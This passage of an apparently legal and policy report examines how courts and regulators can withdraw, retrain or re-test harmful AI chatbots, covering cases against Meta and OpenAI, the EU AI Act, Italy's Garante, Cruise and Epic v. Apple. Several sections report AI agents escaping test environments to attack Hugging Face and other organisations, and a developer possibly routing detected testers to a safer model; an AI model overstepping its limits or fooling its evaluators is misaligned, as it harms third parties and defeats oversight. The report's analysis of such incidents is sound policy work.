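The changes protect only users in New Mexico. Retraining a chatbot changes it for everyone who uses that version, while a classifier or system prompt can apply to users in a single state. A company that wants to do no more than a state court requires is therefore likely to choose a classifier or system prompt, which is also easier to remove when the five years are over.

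Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes and will appeal. The five-year period started with the ruling, but it pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The pause stops Meta from using up the five years in litigation, but it doesn't help a teenager who is 16 now and may be an adult before the appeal is over.

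New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained about decades-old laws that limit what his office can do, according to KANW (2026). The decision comes from one trial judge, and courts in other states don't have to follow it. Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case with an abatement fund, but he did have a precedent for ordering a detailed repair. In 1974 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Hobbs improve the waste water from its sewage plant and connect people with polluted wells to a new supply.

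### Florida's case against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and helped people who carried out mass shootings. Florida asks for damages and for penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation. It also wants orders to stop OpenAI from collecting the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent and from misrepresenting the risks. The complaint asks the court to end the nuisance, but doesn't expressly ask for an order to retrain or re-test a model.

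Florida went much further in September, when it asked for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state wants the court to:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT
- restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

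*Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. Altman had publicly supported a slowdown in AI development, and the state's motion cites this in support of an injunction: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is a weak legal argument, because a company can want a rule that binds all its competitors and still oppose an order that binds only itself. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling on the motion.

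Florida's request about new models is the most ambitious and probably the hardest to win. Florida wants an interim order, which courts grant only under strict conditions. To comply, OpenAI would also need to know what counts as an independent guardrail, who decides whether one is good enough, and whether "developing" includes early experiments. Biedscheid refused New Mexico's algorithm requests partly because they were vague, and this one is not much clearer. An order requiring a named outside tester to approve each model before its release in Florida would be easier to follow.

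The evidence also doesn't match the order very well. The June complaint is mostly about people whom ChatGPT harmed in conversation. The motion adds several incidents in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers. Those incidents are a reason to control how OpenAI tests its models, but they are little help in deciding whether a 15-year-old should be able to use ChatGPT for homework.

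A court could grant part of the motion. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, the Eighth Judicial District Court in Clark County, Nevada, granted part of the state's request for a preliminary injunction over Meta's Messenger app and refused the rest. Florida's request for a ban on minors has a better chance than its request for a halt on development, because the ban is specific and similar to rules that legislatures have passed.

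### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over one of the incidents that Florida mentions. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents attacking for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI missed earlier signs of trouble and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

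By calling the break-in a "warning shot", OpenAI has accepted that the danger is real, and California will surely use the phrase to argue that the company should have seen the attack coming. The state's 80-plus incidents would also help it show that the threat continues, which an isolated attack might not.

California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, much as New Mexico relied on a consumer law and nuisance. But the harm came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so withdrawing or retraining a public chatbot would not address it. An order that fitted the allegations would cover the test environment, such as by requiring OpenAI to keep experimental models off the internet and monitor them. A re-test would then have to examine both the model's behavior and whether the containment works.

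### What injured people have asked for

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They said that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. They asked for damages and an order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents controls, end conversations about methods of self-harm, and refuse such requests in a way users can't get around. They also asked for an independent monitor to audit OpenAI's compliance every quarter.

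The Raines sued under the Unfair Competition Law in a state court, where *Lyons* doesn't apply. Their request is closer than Florida's to what the man in the chatbot case needs, because each item addresses a way in which they say the product failed their son. But one item, ending such conversations, might make things worse by cutting off people whom they help. A judge might do better to require a safe response and let clinicians define it.

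In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe in a stalking case asked a San Francisco court for urgent help. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) requests an emergency order, a hearing on a longer one, and early access to evidence. A claimant like Doe has an advantage over a bereaved family in seeking such an order, because a stalker may still threaten her. The order she needs can also be very narrow. Closing one user's account withdraws the model from only one person, so the developer can hardly claim hardship.

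Sorted by type, the main demands look like this:

| Claimant | Withdraw | Retrain or modify | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico (ordered) | No | Block sexualised chats involving minors | Only a target for detecting abuse material |
| Florida (requested) | Bar minors in the state | Change ChatGPT's human-like manner | Possibly, if "guardrails" include outside tests |
| The Raines (requested) | No | Refuse self-harm requests and end such conversations | Quarterly audits |

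New Mexico's success came in the middle column of the table. No party in the table has asked for a re-test with a set sample size and pass mark to show whether a repaired chatbot is safe enough to return to use. It would be sensible to request one in a complaint.

### The free-speech objection

A developer can argue that a chatbot's answers are speech and that an order to change them is censorship. US courts haven't resolved this question. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

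An order that a model not encourage self-harm could raise a First Amendment problem. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court considered the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, but that a ban on advising or encouraging suicide violated the First Amendment. Although the case concerned a criminal law about what one person may tell another, a developer would cite it. The plaintiff could reply that he wants the court to correct a faulty product, and that no person chose the words that injured him.

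Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbots than it was for Facebook in the Rohingya case, because a chatbot composes its own replies. This may be why Biedscheid did not mention Section 230 when he imposed the chatbot restrictions, though he discussed it at length when he refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms.

The objection affects the three orders differently. A ban on minors keeps them from much harmless material. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Florida's request for an injunction against Snapchat because the state's law limiting children's social media accounts was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). The Eleventh Circuit later let Florida enforce the law while litigation continued (News From The States, *Attorney general will now 'aggressively enforce' social media ban on minors*). Florida therefore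 has more reason to expect its request to keep minors off ChatGPT to succeed than it would have had in the summer of 2025.

Orders to retrain are most vulnerable when they govern how a chatbot talks about ordinary subjects. An order based on Florida's objection to the word "I" would affect almost every conversation, including those about tax or cooking. A ban on a narrow harmful function is easier to defend. xAI, for example, failed to block a Minnesota law on "nudification" tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nude images. Such a law targets something a product does to a particular victim and allows its other functions to continue.

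A re-test restricts speech least, because it measures the model's answers without dictating them. It comes closer to an impermissible restriction if the model can't return until it passes, because the pass mark then determines which answers the public may receive. A judge can reduce that risk by limiting the test to dangerous replies. The cap on refusals also helps by protecting users' access to lawful information.

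### Courts outside the United States

Courts in some other countries let organisations ask for an order on behalf of people who haven't sued. In Italy, trade unions challenged the system that Deliveroo, a food delivery company, used to decide which riders could book their shifts first. Riders lost points if they missed a booked shift or cancelled it late, whatever the reason. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held that this discriminated against riders who were ill or on strike. The unions didn't have to identify a particular rider who had lost work and was about to lose more.

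The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision. Deliveroo had already stopped using the booking system, so there was nothing left to withdraw. Publication at least let riders learn what had been wrong with the system, which would count as satisfaction on the UN's list. But the order didn't require anyone to test the replacement for the same fault, and a new system that didn't account for the reasons for an absence could have been just as bad for sick riders.

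In March 2022, while the São Paulo metro was still introducing facial recognition, a court ordered it to stop capturing passengers' faces for that purpose. Public defenders and civil society groups had requested the order on behalf of passengers in general, and the court granted it before trial. If *Lyons* had applied, a passenger would have had to show that the system was likely to harm him personally, which is difficult when the operator controls the information about how it works. An interim order can be lifted later, but it keeps people from being scanned in the meantime.

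The EU's Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828), which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations such as consumer associations ask a court to stop a company from breaking certain EU laws. They don't have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless, and consumers don't have to sign up to the case. The court can grant a provisional order if the matter is urgent, and can make the company publish the decision or a correction.

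This would suit the family of someone who had died. A consumer association could ask for the order, the family could claim compensation separately, and nobody would need to show that the chatbot was about to injure the same person again. The directive's list of laws includes the EU AI Act and rules on data protection, unfair commercial practices and product safety. But the association has to prove a breach of a listed law, so the directive would not help if the chatbot was dangerous without breaking any of them.

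## What regulators can order

A regulator can act against a dangerous chatbot without waiting for a lawsuit, and it doesn't have to show that the same person will be harmed again. But it needs a law that authorizes it to act. The EU now has such a law, which covers AI systems and the models inside them. Elsewhere, authorities have mostly used older powers over personal data or vehicles to take AI products out of service.

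### Orders against an AI system in the EU

The EU AI Act has a procedure for systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 79*, it works like this:

1. A national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules in a member state, has "sufficient reason" to think that a system presents such a risk. It must then check whether the system complies with the Act, with particular attention to vulnerable groups.
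2. If it finds a breach, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days.
3. The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU that it offers the system.
4. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the authority bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
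5. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the breach concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

Fifteen working days is far too short to retrain a large model from scratch, so a developer that needed to do so would have to withdraw the chatbot in the meantime. The evaluation in the first step has no deadline, so the whole procedure could take much longer than three weeks.

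The second step requires a breach, which is a harder problem for the man in the chatbot case. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a general chatbot normally isn't one. Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous, but only if the system is high-risk. An authority could therefore be certain that the chatbot encourages self-harm and still lack a clear basis for an order. It might argue that the chatbot unlawfully exploits vulnerable people, but the ban on such exploitation concerns vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and not every user in crisis is vulnerable for one of those reasons. General product safety law might fill the gap.

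The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. Its amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The date for systems built into regulated products is now August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which could discourage companies from repairing faulty designs.

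One new rule comes close to a guarantee of non-repetition. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to produce such material, as well as any system that foreseeably and reproducibly does so if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse. The recitals list data cleaning, refusal training and classifiers as possible safeguards and leave the choice to the provider. A similar rule for self-harm would give an authority the breach it needs to act in the chatbot case.

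### Two supervisors for one faulty model

The amendments also changed who gives the orders. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The chatbot developer's own app would therefore fall to the AI Office, while the study-help app would fall to a national authority, even though both run on the same model. A national authority that suspects the developer can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

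The AI Office can inspect business premises, order access to a system and appoint outside experts. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can then offer commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case closes. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

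If the company ignores an order, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. If that company earned a third of its turnover from the chatbot, it would lose more than €9 million a day by switching it off, so the daily penalty alone might not persuade it to comply. The AI Office can also fine the company and restrict or withdraw the system.

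### Orders against the model

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and can run inside many products. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request that a provider:

- comply with its basic duties, such as documenting the model
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU
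- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The term "request" is misleading, because the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

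The evaluation is the closest thing in the Act to a re-test. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including its source code. Article 93 doesn't require a second evaluation after the provider makes its changes, but the Commission could ask for one as part of the provider's binding commitments.

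The text is also vague about when the Commission may order a withdrawal. The second measure is tied to an evaluation, but the third, withdrawal, is subject only to the general condition that any request be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes all three measures as responses to a breach or a serious systemic risk. On that reading, the chatbot's developer could argue that encouraging self-harm is a fault in one product, not a systemic risk. The Commission could reply that several million people use the model and that the fault affects every app built on it.

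An order under Article 93 could at least protect users of both apps without a separate order from a national authority.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. By early December it had not announced any order to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, according to Euronews (*EU’s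 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the models involved were still experimental.

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. These discussions may get a model repaired sooner than a contested order would, but their results are hard to judge from outside, because a company can change a model after a private meeting without anyone publishing what was wrong with it.

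### Powers to stop AI in other countries

Perez surveyed forty instruments and found seven with a binding stop requirement, including the EU AI Act. Article 93 of the Act is the only binding provision in the seven that applies to a general-purpose model itself. The table shows the other six instruments.

| Law | What triggers a stop | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | Regulators suspend the service |
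| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Provider refuses to make corrections | Regulators order the service to stop |
| South Korea, informatization law | Imminent harm to life or body | A government agency requests an emergency shutdown |
| South Korea, AI law (2026) | Breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The minister orders the company to end or correct the breach |
| Vietnam, AI law (2026) | Serious incident | The authority requires suspension, recall or reassessment |
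| California, AI Transparency Act | Another company disables the system's labelling of AI content | The provider revokes that company's licence |

China's 2023 measures come close to imposing a duty to retrain. A provider that finds illegal content in its chatbot's output must stop generating it and correct the problem by means such as "model optimization training". But the measures mainly serve to control information, so regulators could use the same power to have a dangerous answer fixed or a politically unwelcome one removed. The 2026 measures are more relevant to the chatbot case because they cover services that imitate human interaction. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop the service, and to keep the records.

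The conditions for using South Korea's shutdown power best fit the case of a chatbot encouraging self-harm, and the company must comply with a shutdown request unless it has good cause not to. But the head of any central government agency can make the request, and Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency. The newer AI law puts one minister in charge, but that minister can act only after finding a breach.

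Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allows all three kinds of order in some form. After a serious incident, the developer must correct, suspend or recall the system, and the authority can also require a reassessment. Perez considers it the most complete national law in the survey. But like the other six, it doesn't fully specify when a stopped system may return, so the authority would have to decide what counts as passing a re-test.

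### The gap in American law

No federal law gives an American agency the power to order a dangerous AI model withdrawn from use. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI created only a voluntary arrangement for early government access to new models. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about stopping a model. When the government wanted Claude Fable 5 taken offline, it had to use export controls.

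California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on the most capable models, require developers to report critical safety incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority the power to interrupt the model after receiving the report, or ensures that the authority has the technical knowledge to decide what to do.

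State laws on companion chatbots come closer to the man's situation. Twelve states passed thirteen such laws in eighteen months. All require the operator to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who mentions suicide to crisis services. None requires the operator to end a dangerous conversation, and a chatbot could give the referral and then encourage self-harm hours later, as the one in the invented case did.

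The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have gone further. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the conversation. This could have saved a life if the moderator read it quickly, but a delay could have left a desperate person without a reply. The moderator would also have worked for the operator.

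The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to stop running a model or cut off access to it after certain incidents. It would also require them to preserve the weights and records, which an injured person might need as evidence. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a shutdown requirement.

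### Italy's data protection orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against three chatbots without needing an AI law. It used its power under EU data protection law to stop companies from processing personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type.

The first was Replika, an app made by the American company Luka that offers users an artificial friend or partner. On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The app had no real age check and had reportedly sent sexual replies to minors. Luka had 20 days to explain what it would do. In June the Garante suspended the ban on conditions that included an age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age check was still deficient. A re-test before the app returned might have caught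 the problems with the age check that the ban had prompted.

The Garante next issued an immediate order against OpenAI on March 30, 2023, ten days after a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost at once. In April the Garante published a list of conditions for OpenAI to meet by the end of the month. OpenAI added a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a screen asking users to confirm their age. It restored access in Italy on April 28.

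The Chinese company DeepSeek was less cooperative. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek offered no changes, and as far as is publicly known, the two sides did not agree on terms for the app's return that year. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so anyone in Italy could still run a downloaded copy without sending data to the company.

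The authority issued its orders quickly and listed what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return, which most AI laws don't do. But data protection law limited what it could demand. It could require a legal basis for using conversations and an age check before use, but it had no obvious way to require that the chatbot respond safely to a suicidal adult who had read the privacy notice and consented to everything.

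### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately, because it had concluded that the vehicles were not safe for the public. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about their safety. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before its driverless cars could return.

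Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a collision. It later resumed some driving with people behind the wheel, but its driverless taxis never returned to California. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

The department could act within 22 days because Cruise needed its permission to operate, and it could withdraw that permission without first winning a lawsuit. No American chatbot needs such a permit. A regulator that relied on Cruise's incomplete account of the crash would have tested whether the car could avoid a pedestrian and missed what the car did afterwards.

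### How courts review a regulator's order

A company can ask a court to cancel an order. The best-known American example followed the April 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which killed eleven workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In response, the Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied vessels to the industry, sued.

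In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a federal district court blocked the halt, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. In the court's view, the department still had to judge the individual risks, even when acting out of caution.

The department then withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed the decision because the injunction had blocked only the first moratorium, not the department's power to impose another. The industry still could not drill, even though it had won its case. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez.

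A regulator that took every companion chatbot offline because one had encouraged self-harm would invite the same objection. Its order would be easier to defend if it had tested each product or shown that they all used the same faulty model. The case also suggests that a developer's court victory may be temporary, since a regulator that loses because its reasons were poor can collect better evidence and try again.

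In the EU, a company can challenge the AI Office's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge does not automatically suspend an order. This protects users while the case continues, but a company with a sound product could lose its customers before it wins.

### Regulators and courts compared

Regulators should know more about AI than judges do, though their expertise is still thin. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). A judge has no such staff. A regulator's larger advantage is that it stays in place after the order, so it can test the next version of a chatbot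 and compare it with a competitor's, while a judge usually moves on to other cases.

Regulators are sometimes faster than courts, but not always. The Garante acted against DeepSeek two days after its first question, while New Mexico's case against Meta took more than two and a half years to produce an order. But the AI Office had not ordered any model off the market four months after its powers began, and a court can grant an emergency injunction within days. The fast orders all came from bodies that could act before hearing the full argument.

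They also required less proof. The Italian authority did not have to show that Replika had injured a child, and Article 79 requires only a "sufficient reason" to open an evaluation. A claimant in court has to prove much more, and in an American federal court must also show a threat to himself. The lower standard makes sense for a short suspension, since someone else may be harmed while the regulator waits for proof. For an order that keeps a useful product offline for years, a regulator should have to prove roughly as much as a claimant would.

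Judges are usually more independent than regulators and so better placed to resist pressure, but they can only decide the cases that somebody brings. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade and promotes European industry, and the president can dismiss the US Commerce Secretary at will. Either regulator might spare a favoured company or punish one that had fallen out with the government. Data protection authorities have stronger legal guarantees of independence, which may partly explain the Garante's willingness to block popular products.

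The injured person has the least influence over a regulator. In court, the man in the chatbot case can choose what to ask for, present evidence and appeal. In the EU he can complain to an authority about a breach of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online tool for this, but the authority only has to take his complaint into account. The amended Act gives the company, but not the complainant, a right to see the AI Office's file. He also isn't included in the talks where the company offers its commitments. Perez points out that in almost every law in the survey, the information that might justify a stop comes from the company. But if a fault appears hours into a private conversation, the user may be the only person who has seen it.

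### When no victim asked for the order

A regulator's order can prevent a harm from happening again without being reparation. If the AI Office makes the developer fix the chatbot after a routine test, the developer has met a duty to the public. It hasn't given the man any of the reparation it owes him, and the office may not know that he exists.

There is a stronger case for calling a regulator's order reparation if it responds to what happened to the victim. The department suspended Cruise after one woman was injured, although she hadn't asked it to. It treated what the car did to her as a wrong that must not happen again, and it exposed an omission in the company's account. It established what the car did about as well as a court judgment could have. But the department could have reached the same decision without ever speaking to her, so it's hard to argue that Cruise owed the suspension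 to her.

A regulator could narrow that gap with little effort by notifying people who had reported an injury, letting them comment on the proposed repair, and including their accounts in its findings. The AI Office already has to publish its decisions, including the company's name and the main content of the decision. By publishing a finding that the chatbot encouraged users to hurt themselves, the office would acknowledge the wrong, which the UN lists as a form of satisfaction. If the office accepts the company's commitments instead, it can close the case without such a finding.

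The order may help the man most in his claim for compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or other safety intervention by an authority. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm he suffered. The man could then use the regulator's findings to prove a defect that he could never have investigated himself. Regulators therefore have a good reason to publish their findings even when the company has already agreed to fix the defect.

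## Checking and enforcing compliance

After a court or regulator orders the developer to delete or repair the chatbot's model, someone has to check whether it did. This is harder than checking a car recall because a model is a file that can be copied easily. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is about 65 gigabytes, and an office connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in about nine minutes. The developer could delete the copy that runs the chatbot and still have others in backups, on an engineer's test machine or with a cloud provider.

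### Proof of deletion and repair

The FTC's deletion orders against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum relied on the companies' own sworn statements. A company's assurance can be weak evidence, as Cambridge Analytica's earlier conduct had shown. Facebook learned in 2015 that the firm had obtained its users' data and demanded that the firm delete the data. The firm certified that the data were gone, but in March 2018 The New York Times reported seeing some of the raw data.

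A manager who signs a sworn statement of compliance risks perjury, which is a personal reason to be careful, but an honest manager can still be wrong if nobody mentioned a backup of the model. A court could ask for better evidence, though every kind has gaps.

The developer could hand over logs of who copied the weights and what data each training run used, but it writes those logs itself and could falsify them. Thudi and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a company could construct a plausible training record that leaves out the disputed data, and so claim to have removed the data's influence without changing the model. Baluta and colleagues (2023) found in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that such forgeries fail if the auditor replays the training and requires an exact match. But training runs on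 thousands of chips are hard to reproduce exactly, so an auditor would probably have to tolerate small differences.

**Controlled access** means keeping the withdrawn weights on a few machines that record every login and block large transfers. This makes it hard to take new copies but does nothing about existing ones. An inspector can also check that a device's old contents are gone. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes how to do this by filling the device's whole memory with random data and asking for it back. A device that returns all of it has no room for its old contents. This check also misses existing copies, since the company may have one on another device.

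In **outside testing of the live service**, a tester checks what the public gets rather than the developer's files. This is the most useful evidence for the chatbot, because its replies injured the man. But it can't show whether the old weights still exist, and the developer might recognise the tester. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers and show them a fake version of its app. A chatbot developer with a router between models could similarly send a tester's messages to a safer one. Testers should therefore use ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify, and the order should forbid the developer from giving testers special treatment.

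It can also be difficult to prove that a new model came from a forbidden one. An examiner who has both models' weights can usually spot fine-tuning, because it leaves most of the weights almost unchanged. Distillation produces a model with its own weights, so comparing them doesn't show that one model came from the other.

A model's behaviour sometimes reveals its origin. In 2024 developers in Beijing showed that Llama 3-V, from a small American team, was a lightly altered copy of their own model. Llama 3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips that the Beijing group had scanned and labelled but never published, and it made the same mistakes as the Beijing model. The American team apologised and withdrew Llama 3-V. Most models have no such distinctive skill, so a court can't rely on having this kind of evidence.

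The evidence of compliance is therefore weakest where deletion matters most, which is when keeping the model is itself part of the wrong. If a company misused people's photos to build a model, testing the public service cannot show that every copy has been deleted. Deletion matters less when a chatbot has encouraged self-harm, because a forgotten backup injures nobody until someone uses it.

### Obeying the words of an order: Epic v. Apple

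A company can do roughly what an order says and still prevent it from working. A recent example from outside AI is the lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, brought against Apple over its App Store rules. Apple took a 30% commission on digital purchases inside apps and didn't let developers tell customers about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere. In September 2021 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred Apple from "prohibiting" developers from including buttons, links or "other calls to action" that led customers to other ways to pay.

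According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion of December 2025, reprinted in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026), Apple considered two plans in response. It could charge nothing on outside purchases but restrict the links, or lift most of the restrictions and charge 27%. It adopted the 27% fee from the second plan and the restrictions from the first.

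The fee alone made the links pointless. An app developer that sent a customer to its own website would pay Apple 27% and then more than 3% to process the payment, so it would pay more than the 30% it was trying to avoid. The restrictions also discouraged customers:

- A "button" had to have the same background as the page around it, which made it invisible as a button.
- The link couldn't appear on the pages where customers bought things.
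- Customers who followed a link saw a full warning first. Apple's staff chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary".

Apple had calculated how many customers would have to give up along the way before app developers lost money by offering a link.

In January 2024 Apple told the court it had complied. Epic disagreed, and Gonzalez Rogers held a six-day hearing in May. She began to suspect during the hearing that Apple was hiding how it had made its decision, so she ordered it to produce its internal documents. Apple said many were confidential legal advice, but it withdrew or lost most of those claims. In April 2025 she found Apple in contempt, banned it from charging any commission on outside purchases, and referred the company and one of its officers to prosecutors.

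The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against Apple, holding that a company can violate the "spirit" of an order without violating its letter. Otherwise, the company could answer every order with a new scheme the judge hadn't thought to forbid. But the court reversed the permanent ban on commissions. A civil contempt sanction must either compensate someone or push the company to obey, and the company must be able to end it by obeying. The original order outlawed only prohibitively high fees, but the ban gave Apple no way to regain the right to charge a reasonable one. The court suggested banning commissions only until the judge had approved a fee.

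In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) whether a court can hold a party in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that does not address the conduct, or only when the order "clearly and unambiguously proscribes the precise conduct at issue". The justices declined to consider Apple's second question, and in August Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the lower-court proceedings. The Court will hear argument on January 11, 2027, according to the docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026).

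Apple argues that it should not be punished for violating the "spirit" of an injunction, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. Epic replies that Apple's standard would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", as Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports. Spotify and Microsoft support Epic, as do 32 states and the District of Columbia, according to Levytam (2026) in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*. States have an interest in the outcome because their attorneys general ask for many of these orders.

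Apple has a reasonable point about fairness. A company that faces contempt should be able to read the order and know what it forbids, and one that can't may play safe by withdrawing a useful product. The Ninth Circuit's rule gives some protection, since a company that follows a reasonable interpretation in good faith should escape contempt. A win might not clear Apple completely, because the appeals court found that the invisible buttons and the fixed wording of the links broke the letter of the order as well.

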